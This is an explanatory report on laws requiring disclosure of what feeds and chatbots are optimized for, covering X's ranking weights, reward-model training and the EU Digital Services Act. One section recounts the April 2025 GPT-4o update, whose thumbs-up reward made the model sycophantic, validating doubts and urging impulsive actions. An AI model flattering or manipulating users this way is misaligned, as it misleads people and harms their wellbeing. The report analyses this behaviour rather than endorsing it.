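# Legal mandates for disclosing what recommender systems and AI models are optimized for

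## How recommender systems and chatbots are optimized, and what a law could make a company disclose

A recommender system is software that selects, orders or gives prominence to the items a user sees, such as posts in a social media feed, videos that play next or search results. The company that runs it designs it to increase a measure, or more often a weighted mix of measures, called its optimization objective. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT also have optimization objectives. The company applies them during training, when it scores a language model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both kinds of system can draw on users' behaviour, such as clicks, watch time or thumbs-up ratings, and users seldom know which behaviour counts or how much.

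Several laws require companies to disclose something about these objectives, and several bills would do so. The European Union has the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the AI Act. Minnesota and Vermont have passed statutes on ranking systems, which the Better Feeds bills also address. Other American laws cover chatbots and the developers of large AI models. These laws and bills differ in whether the public or only an authority sees the information. Such texts use terms like "parameters", "weights" and "metrics", and what those terms cover depends on how the systems work.

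### How a feed ranks posts

X, which was called Twitter until 2023, has the best-documented feed. It is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Twitter said in 2023 that its system picks a handful of posts for each user from roughly 500 million posted each day.

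The software first gathers candidates, some 1,700 of them in the version that Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined. Some come from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Records of such actions are engagement signals, and the model has learned to predict them from past behaviour. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

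score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The probabilities come from data and vary by user and post, while people at the company choose the weights. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines weights in its *Better Feeds Model Bill* as the numeric settings that control a recommender's output at a high level across the whole user base, such as how much each factor contributes to an item's rank.

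Twitter published its weights in the spring of 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had done so before. He also noted that the formula was not in the code Twitter had just released. Platforms adjust weights too often to keep them in the code, so Twitter had to publish them in a separate file. It had already changed that file once by the time he wrote.

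A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study that reuses the published figures. Social Media Today lists +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. PostEverywhere, a software vendor citing Twitter's documentation, gives −74 for negative feedback (asking to see less, blocking or muting) and −369 for a report. X has since changed these weights, but the example below uses them. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph and post B is a provocative claim about politics. Suppose the model has produced the following invented probabilities for one user and these two posts.

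| Action | 2023 weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.6% | −0.444 |
| Score | | | 0.181 | | 0.141 |

On the three positive signals alone, B outscores A by 0.585 to 0.255 because of the weight on replies, even though the user is four times as likely to like A. Adding negative feedback puts A first, although fewer than one user in a hundred would give any. So a company could truthfully publish the list "likes, retweets, replies, negative feedback" and readers still couldn't tell which post ranks first.

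X's later releases have varied widely in content. Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version of the code and found 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0. X had not published the configuration that held the working values. Five of the weights concern dwell time, which is how long a user pauses on a post. Narayanan was glad that he saw no sign of dwell time in the 2023 formula, because people linger over trashy posts they would never choose to share. Outsiders could not tell from the 2025 code whether X had started to reward it.

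In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a new repository. Its documentation, xAI's *X Algorithm*, describes a final score that is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Researchers told Engadget that the code did not offer transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it gives to different signals when ranking posts, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article in the Russian trade press. A like still has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, while a reply is down to 5. Copying a post's link, presumably to send it to someone outside X, has a weight of 20, the largest positive weight among the familiar actions. Negative weights include −43.2 for "not interested",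 −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, gives the same values for replies and copied links.

The weights in the list multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. Readers who missed this divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim that spread until X's engineers added a clarification the next day. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post, a typical chance of reporting it would be below 0.005%, so the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts less than 0.012. A published weight is therefore easy to misread without knowing roughly how large the probability it multiplies usually is.

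According to Antipov, the August release also contains the code that trains and serves the ranking model, the visibility filters and the systems that score spam. For experiments, it supplies synthetic data and scaled-down configurations instead of users' real behaviour, which Narayanan had already said a platform cannot release without violating privacy. An outsider can run the ranker but cannot reproduce what a particular person saw on a particular day, because the real data is missing and some settings vary between experimental groups. A configuration file also lists the value 20 for a copied link without the reason for it. To learn the reason, an outsider would need to see the company's experiments and know what it was trying to increase when it ran them.

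### How post-training shapes a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it answers users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company first trains the text-predicting model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company's software rates them according to one or more reward signals, and an update makes high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely.

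Many of those ratings originally come from people, but people are far too slow to score every answer in a training run. Developers therefore commonly train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate each answer.

1. The developer collects ratings. Paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or ordinary users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
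2. The developer trains the reward model to predict the rating from the prompt and the answer. With comparisons, the usual method gives each answer a score r and fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). With thumbs data, the model can simply predict the chance of a thumbs-up.
3. The chatbot trains against those predictions. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well, over a great many rounds.

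The chatbot therefore learns to maximize predicted approval. If raters or users tend to approve of responses they shouldn't, an accurate reward model will predict that approval, and the chatbot will learn to give those responses.

Developers rarely rely on one signal. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (its public statement of how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer. It writes that the set of signals, "and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". The arithmetic is close to that of the feed formula, but it combines reward signals instead of predicted likes and replies.

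An example with invented numbers shows how the weighting can affect the reward. A user tells a chatbot about a plan to leave a job and open a café, and attaches a budget that doesn't add up. A candid answer points out the budget problem, while a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The main reward model, trained on judgments from careful raters, scores the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. A thumbs-up predictor gives the candid answer a 0.40 chance of a thumbs-up and the flattering one a 0.90 chance. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

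| Answer | Main reward model only | Thumbs-up predictor weighted 20% | Thumbs-up predictor weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

When thumbs-up feedback has a weight of 20%, training still favours candour. Above two sevenths, or about 29%, it favours flattery, as it does at 40%. The sentence "we use thumbs-up feedback in training" would be true at any of these weights.

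Chatbots differ from feeds in when their scores are computed, and this matters a great deal for legal drafting. A feed computes its scores every time someone opens the app, so changing a weight reorders posts almost at once, and today's weights explain today's ranking. A chatbot's reward is used during training to adjust the model's internal parameters, and it isn't computed when a user asks a question. Finding out what shaped an answer therefore requires information about a training run that ended weeks or months earlier.

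### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a change of roughly this kind in the spring of 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One adjustment added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the model's tendency to please the user at the expense of being accurate or useful. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

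The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained the model had become fawning. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and linked this behaviour to concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

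OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares results. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

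The public knows about the reward only from two accounts that OpenAI wrote voluntarily after the rollback had begun. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dated 29 April, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, on 2 May, described the added signal and the failure of the tests. OpenAI had not announced the update before launch because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had included too little information.

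The second account is unusually frank but omits the main quantities. OpenAI did not publish the weight of the thumbs signal, the full list of other signals, or a comparison of the model trained with and without the thumbs data. How much that data contributed to the sycophancy is therefore OpenAI's own tentative judgement, and the company also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not explain whether a separate reward model had learned from the thumbs ratings. It refers throughout to "reward signals", while DeepLearning.AI's article uses "reward models", a reasonable guess at the mechanism but not OpenAI's term.

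### Three places where an objective enters

User approval influenced both the reward used to train the GPT-4o update, which included users' thumbs ratings, and the decision to launch it, which drew on OpenAI's A/B tests. Those tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers and usage patterns. This helps explain why OpenAI didn't catch the problem in the tests, since a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well when approval is what's measured.

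A developer can optimize a product for an objective through the training reward or through its choice among candidate versions, and either can work without the other. For example, a developer could remove every engagement signal from its reward, train ten candidate versions that differ slightly for incidental reasons, test each on a sample of users, and release the one whose users come back most often. Repeated over a year of updates, that selection pushes the product towards whatever brings people back, even though the reward never included it. A measure that a company uses in this way, such as retention or weekly users, is called a product metric. Feeds have the same division, since X's weights are separate from the experiments X uses to decide whether to keep a new set.

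Companies also set targets for their teams. A team whose bonuses or headcount depend on how much time users spend on the product has a reason to try reward signals, weights and features that increase that time, and to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. The *Better Feeds Model Bill* would make platforms publish the objectives, key results and performance metrics they use to evaluate the product teams that design recommender systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that these show consumers what the algorithms are for, without requiring companies to disclose the many technical metrics behind them. The argument is plausible for chatbots too, although the bill addresses platforms with recommender systems. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update can't be used to test the argument because it doesn't include any team targets.

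A company could fairly easily satisfy a disclosure duty that covers only one of the three places while pursuing the same objective in another. For example, it could publish an unobjectionable list of reward signals but choose which versions to release by how well they retain users. It could also set its teams a target of "user satisfaction" without changing its ranking weights.

### Questions to put to each law

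A disclosure law must first define whom it covers. It may do so by the type of service, the number of users, the computing power used to build a model, or the use of personal data to rank items. A definition that clearly covers a feed can exclude a chatbot if it refers to "items" that a system selects or orders, because an answer that a model composes may not count as an item.

Requiring a company to disclose "what the system is optimized for" can mean at least five things, some of which reveal much more than others.

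| What the company discloses | Example for a feed | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "To show you relevant posts" | "To give helpful and safe answers" |
| Inputs | Likes, replies, dwell time | Raters' comparisons, thumbs ratings |
| Weights | Reply 5, like 0.5 | The share of each reward signal in the total |
| Metrics | Time spent, as a target for the feed team | Retention, as a ground for choosing a release |
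| Experiments | Results of a test of new weights | A/B results for a candidate version |

One way to judge the rows is by what each disclosure would have shown about the April 2025 update. A statement of purpose would have read the same before and after it. A list of inputs would have shown that thumbs ratings had been added to the reward, a helpful warning but not an alarming one, since OpenAI calls that signal often useful. The weights would have shown how much influence the primary signal had lost. The metrics would have shown that user approval also helped decide whether to launch. The experiment results would have been reassuring, because they were good.

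OpenAI began rolling out the update and finished rolling it back in less than a week, and it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. An annual statement could miss all of these changes. Feeds can change even faster. When Twitter first released its code, its owner, Elon Musk, said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

The recipient of a disclosure also matters, because users, regulators, independent researchers and paid auditors can each use different material. A user can act on a plain statement that replies count ten times as much as likes. A regulator or a researcher can work through configuration files and experiment logs, but a company will resist publishing these on the grounds that they are trade secrets or would help spammers. Narayanan considers the spam risk manageable because platforms have ways to detect people who game a ranking system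 and to make the system harder to game.

Last, somebody has to check that the disclosure is true, and X's experience suggests that this is the hardest part. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 points where the running system depends on something X had not released. Another 36 references pointed to settings that no longer existed, but these were in old code that the current feed never reaches. A less careful auditor would have reported them as findings about the live system. Even if a company published all its code, outsiders could not confirm that it was the code the company runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to open X's whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to compare it with the running system. That comparison would be the right test, but X would choose its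 timing and terms. Bekavac and Mayer want auditors to also have the production configuration and the logs that show which mechanisms are active, and they see the Digital Services Act's data access rules as a way to get them.

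## The EU rule that platforms explain their recommender systems

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 to regulate online services that carry other people's content. Its duties vary by type of service and increase with size. Article 27 requires online platforms to publish an explanation of how their recommender systems choose what to suggest. Online platforms are services, such as social networks, video sites and marketplaces, that store what users provide and spread it to the public. Micro and small companies are exempt, but the rule applies to all other platforms regardless of how many users they have.

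### What Article 27 requires

The first paragraph of the article requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language, the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options users have to change or influence them. The text, which Prighter's *Recommender system transparency* reproduces in full, contains no template and no timetable for updates. The explanation is public, but few people open the terms and conditions. A company that retunes its feed every few days can probably comply with wording general enough to stay accurate after each change.

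Under the second paragraph, the main parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information to the user. They must include at least the criteria that are "most significant" in determining the suggestions and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".

Article 27 contains no test for deciding which criteria are "most significant", and the criterion with the largest weight may not have the largest effect on a post's score. X's August 2026 weights are 20 for a copied link and 0.5 for a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link (both figures invented), the like adds 0.025 to the score and the copied link adds 0.010. The like therefore has more effect on where this post appears, even though the copied link has 40 times the weight. A platform could defend naming either as the more significant criterion.

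The duty to give reasons is oddly worded because, read literally, it covers the reasons for the parameters' relative importance but not the relative importance itself. In practice, a company can hardly explain why replies count for more than likes without revealing that they do, so users should at least learn the order, though the company needn't disclose the numbers. X did almost the reverse in its August release, which showed that copied links had a weight forty times that of a like but didn't explain why. With both the number and the reason, a reader could judge whether the reason justified so large a weight.

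The third paragraph requires a platform with several options for ordering information to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, through a function that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ordering happens. It doesn't oblige a platform to create options, so a small video site with one ranking system and no settings can comply by explaining that system.

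### Whether the main parameters include the objective

Suppose a video site's terms name watch history as the most significant criterion for its recommendations. From one user's history, the site predicts that the user would watch video A for eight minutes and video B for four. From the same history, it predicts a 40% chance that the user would afterwards call A worth the time, and an 80% chance for B. A system built to maximize watch time would rank A first, while one built to maximize satisfaction would rank B first. The site's terms would be accurate for either system, because both rely on watch history more than on anything else.

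The site would also have to give reasons for the importance of watch history. It would disclose its objective if it said that watch history best predicts how long you will keep watching, but a company would probably publish something more like "it helps us find videos you may enjoy," which doesn't disclose the objective. A user's lawyer could argue that only the real reason satisfies the article. In a system built to increase a measure, a criterion matters because it helps predict or raise that measure, so giving the real reason requires naming the measure.

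The drafting history counts against this argument. An early parliamentary draft included "the objective of the optimisation" among the items platforms would have to disclose, according to a Euractiv report by Luca Bertuzzi excerpted in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021). The European Parliament (2022) kept the item in the position it adopted that January, before negotiating the final text with the member states' governments. The final article omits it and several other things.

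| Subject | Parliament's position, January 2022 | Article 27 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Terms and conditions, plus a page easily found from where the platform recommends content | Terms and conditions |
| Criteria | The most significant, individually or collectively | The most significant |
| Relative importance | The relative importance itself | The reasons for it |
| Objective | "what objectives the relevant system has been optimised for" | No separate item |
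| Users' behaviour | The role it plays in producing the outputs | No separate item |
| Trade secrets | An express safeguard | No such sentence |

As the fourth row shows, lawmakers considered a clear sentence about objectives but adopted the article without it. A platform's lawyer could reasonably infer that they didn't mean to require disclosure of objectives, but the omission isn't conclusive. The item on users' behaviour was also dropped, yet a platform whose most significant criterion is watch history plainly still has to mention it. The adopted list also begins with "at least", and the general duty to explain why a platform suggests something is broad enough to include the system's purpose.

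Article 27 is probably best read as not requiring a platform to state the objective itself, but as forbidding it to give a reason that conceals the real one. Proving such a breach would require internal documents, which users don't have, though regulators and approved researchers can seek data under Article 40. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the main enforcer of the Act against the largest services, hasn't settled whether this reading is correct. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the obligations on recommender systems as still largely vague.

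### The option without profiling

Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. The Commission designates a service as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes profiling in plain language as the use of automated systems to personalize content or advertisements from patterns in a person's data or behaviour (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026).

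The familiar example of a feed without profiling is a chronological list of posts from the accounts a user follows. It orders posts only by time, so its ranking has no engagement objective. But Article 38 also permits a video site to rank videos by how long the public as a whole watches them and show everyone the same list. That ranking would involve no profiling but would still favour whatever holds people's attention. A user who opts out of profiling may therefore still get a feed ranked for engagement, and choosing that feed does not reveal what the default one is meant to increase.

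Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, point out that auditors can confirm that a platform offers an alternative mode but can't easily tell whether that mode eliminates profiling. The mode might only reduce some data inputs while still targeting people's behaviour by other means.

### What platforms publish, and whether it is accurate

TikTok's description of the searches it suggests around its videos is a fair example of how little a platform can say. According to *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025), the company tells video makers on its Creator Academy pages that it generates these suggestions with AI from a "variety of factors". It names two, the comments on a video and what other people search for after watching it.

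That leaves out most of what Article 27 lists. TikTok doesn't identify the remaining factors, and the researchers could not tell whether they include audio transcripts or video descriptions. The description also doesn't show which of the two named factors matters more, or why. It doesn't state the objective either. The suggestions might be optimized for clicks, time spent in the app or purchases, and the same two factors could be used for any of these. TikTok's account also implies that the suggestions come from users and that the company only collects the conversation around a video. The researchers believe the existing documentation fails to meet Article 27(1), which they think arguably covers search suggestions.

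TikTok has also attached short explanations to individual videos. Article 27 requires a general explanation in the terms, not one for each video, but individual explanations are easier to test because a researcher controls what a test account has done. Solarova and colleagues cite an audit in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. It is unclear from this figure how often TikTok's other explanations were wrong, or whether the error came from the ranking system or from the software that picks an explanation afterwards. Some of the explanatory features that the researchers documented had disappeared by the time *Beyond the Checkbox* appeared, so that part of the work would now be hard to repeat.

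An auditor who compares a platform's explanation with other material from the same platform may therefore be comparing one inaccurate account with another. Very large services must undergo an independent audit every year, and the reports go to the Commission. Solarova and colleagues read four reports from the first round, about 180 pages in total, which were published in late 2024 and covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok.

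The firms tested the same duty, user control under Article 27(3), in different ways. At YouTube, EY inspected the recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the user's choice influenced the main parameters, but it gave no measure of how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users had a directly and easily accessible function for choosing a recommender option. The two Meta reports are nearly identical, although the platforms differ. KPMG wrote that it could not determine whether TikTok's options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period, because it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made.

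TikTok's auditor reached negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones despite comparable difficulties. Solarova and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistent standards. This pattern also gives an auditor that wants to keep its client a reason to replace some tests with assertions, though the four reports don't prove that any auditor did so. The researchers saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

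Part of the trouble is that the auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. They inspect documents and samples of code, watch procedures and repeat some of them, interview managers, and seek confirmation from third parties. This works reasonably well for financial records, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow. But a recommender system retrains on new data and changes through constant experiments, so a test result may be out of date within a month.

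Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, in which researchers create accounts, give them different behaviour and compare what the platform recommends. These tests would catch a false statement about comments but would be less useful for identifying an objective. If longer viewing leads to more videos of the same kind, the platform may be maximizing watch time or treating it as evidence of satisfaction. The recommendations would be much the same either way. Company records of ranking targets and experiments could show which is true.

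Within Article 27, the four-report study also concentrates on user controls rather than on the basic question of whether the main parameters in a platform's terms match the system it runs. Earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite found that neither "plain and intelligible language" nor "most significant" has a settled definition, so platforms and their auditors have to set their own benchmarks.

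### Enforcement

The Commission obtained its first detailed promises about recommender transparency from AliExpress, the marketplace owned by China's Alibaba Group. The Commission opened formal proceedings in March 2024 and made a set of commitments binding on 18 June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025), AliExpress agreed to give both registered and unregistered visitors a user-friendly choice about personalization in each of its recommender systems, and to explain in plain language how it recommends products. The explanation must appear in the terms and conditions, in a Transparency Centre and on the search results page. Placing it on the search results page goes beyond the wording of Article 27 and resembles the more visible placement that Parliament had wanted.

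The commitments last five years. An independent Monitoring Trustee receives reports from AliExpress and gives the Commission its views. Any breach of a commitment counts as a breach of the Act and can lead to a fine. This is considerably stronger supervision than a disclosure in a platform's terms normally gets. But the published commitments don't require AliExpress to disclose weights or state objectives. In *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, Chapman (2025) of the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that AliExpress should disclose all categories of input data and their weights, which would be more valuable than the "easily accessible information" it promised. Chapman also notes that the Commission's announcement leaves open whether AliExpress made more detailed commitments in confidence.

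The European Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026). The fine was for breaching the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, above all the sale of illegal products, not for explaining its recommendations poorly. Fortune (2026) reported that AliExpress had until 20 October to submit a plan to fix the breach. The company called the fine disproportionate.

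The investigation of Shein, the online fashion retailer, may be a more direct test. On 17 February 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings into the transparency of Shein's recommender systems, its addictive design and its sale of illegal products. *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) summarizes the law as requiring Shein to disclose the main parameters of its recommender systems and offer at least one easily accessible option without profiling for each. The announcement doesn't mention objectives. But the Commission is also investigating the points and rewards that Shein gives consumers for engagement. If the Commission found that Shein also tuned its recommendations to increase engagement, it would have to decide whether an explanation that omitted this was adequate.

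The most developed litigation took place in a Dutch court and concerned users' control over their feeds. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organization, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen a chronological feed to a profiled one whenever they closed the app or moved to another section. On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ruled in urgent summary proceedings that this violated Articles 27(3) and 38. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, reports that the court also found this to be a "dark pattern", a manipulative design of the kind Article 25 prohibits, because having to choose again each time wears users down.

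The court ordered Meta to preserve the choice and to make it directly and easily accessible where it wasn't, including on the Facebook home page and in the Reels sections of both services. In its audits for the period to June 2024, EY had described broadly the same functions as directly and easily accessible. The interface may have changed in between, so the court didn't necessarily contradict EY, but it is hard to take much reassurance from the positive audit opinions.

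Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch parliamentary elections on 29 October, because the matter would no longer be urgent, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri observes that accepting both arguments would have meant no change at all. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though about 4% of users would not get them until mid-March.

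The appeal left open whether Meta had broken the Act. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had, but said that it still disagreed and would pursue the matter in full proceedings. On 10 March the court upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It also argued that Instagram's small downward arrow was too obscure a way to reach the other feed, but the court rejected this because it thought people would recognize a drop-down menu.

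Bits of Freedom reported on 21 May that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, and Meta has maintained that European regulators, not national courts, should handle the issue. Regulators have moved more slowly than the courts. Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to Coimisiún na Meán in April 2025. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because its EU subsidiary is in Ireland, opened two investigations on 5 May 2026 into whether Facebook and Instagram obstruct or manipulate users' choice of a feed that isn't based on profiling. It can fine Meta up to 6% of turnover. The Commission has published no official interpretation of Article 27(3). In August 2025 it was still looking for outside experts to model, among other things, how often people use such controls.

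None of this litigation concerns the written explanation. Meta could permanently preserve every user's choice of feed without disclosing what its default feed maximizes. The Commission has used other parts of the Act to address the effects of ranking itself. On 6 November 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of similar and sometimes harmful videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding rests on how TikTok assessed and reduced risks, so the Commission can pursue such a case without making TikTok publish what its feed is optimized for.

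### Search engines and generated answers

Article 27 names only providers of online platforms, and the Act treats search engines as a separate kind of service. Google therefore has to publish main parameters for YouTube under this article but not for its search engine. Article 38 does cover very large search engines, but the definition of a recommender system in Article 3(s), which the law firm William Fry quotes, may exclude them. It describes a system that works at least partly automatically and that an online platform uses to suggest specific information in its interface or to prioritize that information, including through the results of a user's search or other ways of determining order or prominence. If only an online platform can have a recommender system, the mention of search engines in Article 38 has no effect. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the definition more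 loosely for Article 38, but it would have no similar reason to add search engines to Article 27.

A generated answer could fit the definition in some settings. If a customer asks a marketplace's shopping assistant for a tent, it might write a paragraph recommending three. The marketplace is an online platform, its sellers supplied the listings, and the assistant has selected and ordered three of them. It shouldn't matter that the recommendations are in prose rather than a row of pictures. The marketplace would then have to name the most significant criteria behind the selection, which might include price, reviews or the commission it earns. TikTok's suggested searches are a similar case, since the company generates the phrases with AI but shows them on a platform, where they lead to users' videos.

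A standalone chatbot is much harder to fit under the rule. When it answers one person privately, the company isn't spreading a user's content to the public, so the service isn't an online platform, whether or not the chatbot counts as a recommender system. Advice on whether to leave a job and open a café is in some sense information the chatbot suggests, but the definition of a recommender system also refers to priority, order and prominence, which implies choosing from existing items. A chatbot composes its advice for each conversation. If a chatbot service has a public gallery of users' creations, the gallery might count as a platform, and the rule would then cover how the gallery is ranked but not the private answers.

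Even for the shopping assistant, it is doubtful that the main parameters would include reward signals. The marketplace could say that the criteria determining its suggestions are those applied when the customer asks (the request, the listings and perhaps past purchases), whereas rewards were used earlier, in training. But Article 27 doesn't limit the criteria to those a system computes at the moment of suggestion, and a reward for customers' approval or completed purchases could well determine which tent the assistant favours. A regulator could argue on that basis that rewards count, though this would stretch a text written for ranked lists.

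Designating a chatbot such as ChatGPT as a very large online search engine would not bring it under Article 27, because that article doesn't cover search engines. Article 38 could apply if the definition of a recommender system were read loosely enough, and the company might then have to offer answers that aren't based on a profile of the user. The same model could produce those answers, with whatever tendencies its training rewards had given it.

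## Access for EU regulators and researchers to data about algorithms

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives regulators and some researchers a way to get the records behind a platform's explanation of its feed. Users have no right to see these records under Article 27. Article 40 applies only to very large online platforms and search engines. A video site with 20 million monthly users in the EU is too small to qualify, so it must explain its recommender system in its terms and conditions but doesn't have to provide data under Article 40.

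Article 40 has one route to data for regulators and another for researchers, each with two parts. The table follows the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

| Paragraph | Who can ask | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| 40(1) | The Commission, or the regulator in the EU country where the company is established | Data needed to monitor and assess compliance with the Act |
| 40(3) | The same regulators | An explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of algorithmic systems |
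| 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through that country's regulator | Data for research on systemic risks, including data that isn't public |
| 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, directly from the company | Data that anyone can already see on the service |

"Systemic risks" are the broad harms that the largest services must assess and reduce, such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and harm to children or public health.

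### What regulators can demand

Paragraph 3 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to disclose an optimization objective. It doesn't use the term, but a company can hardly explain the design and logic of a ranking system without stating what it built the system to increase. "Testing" should cover the experiments that led the company to choose its weights. A product team's targets, including any tied to bonuses, are less clearly covered because they aren't part of an algorithmic system. The Commission could still ask about them through its general power to request information, or by interviewing employees who agree to talk.

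The Council of the European Union's September 2022 text required only platforms to give this explanation. The final wording also requires it of search engines, including Google Search, which Article 27 does not cover.

A regulator may use paragraph 3 only to check compliance with the Act, but this limit is fairly loose. The Commission can't judge whether a platform's published "main parameters" are accurate without knowing the real ones. It also can't easily judge whether a company has reduced the risks of its feed without knowing what the feed is meant to maximize.

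The Commission can also check the answers. Under Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, it can order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. It can require the company to retain documents, and it can appoint outside experts to help. Article 69 lets it inspect the company's premises and demand explanations of its IT systems and algorithms there. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. These powers could solve the problem that outside auditors of X's code could not overcome, since inspectors can ask for the configuration the company actually runs.

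Most of what regulators learn this way is regulator-only disclosure, which the company must give to an authority but need not publish. Article 40(2) requires regulators to take due account of trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission's November 2026 announcement about TikTok gives an idea of how much reaches the public. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), it explains that the feed uses signals such as watching and liking, and treats them as "positive signs of interest" even when the videos concern weight loss or body image. This explanation identifies two inputs but gives neither their weights nor the measure TikTok wants to increase.

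### How a researcher's request proceeds

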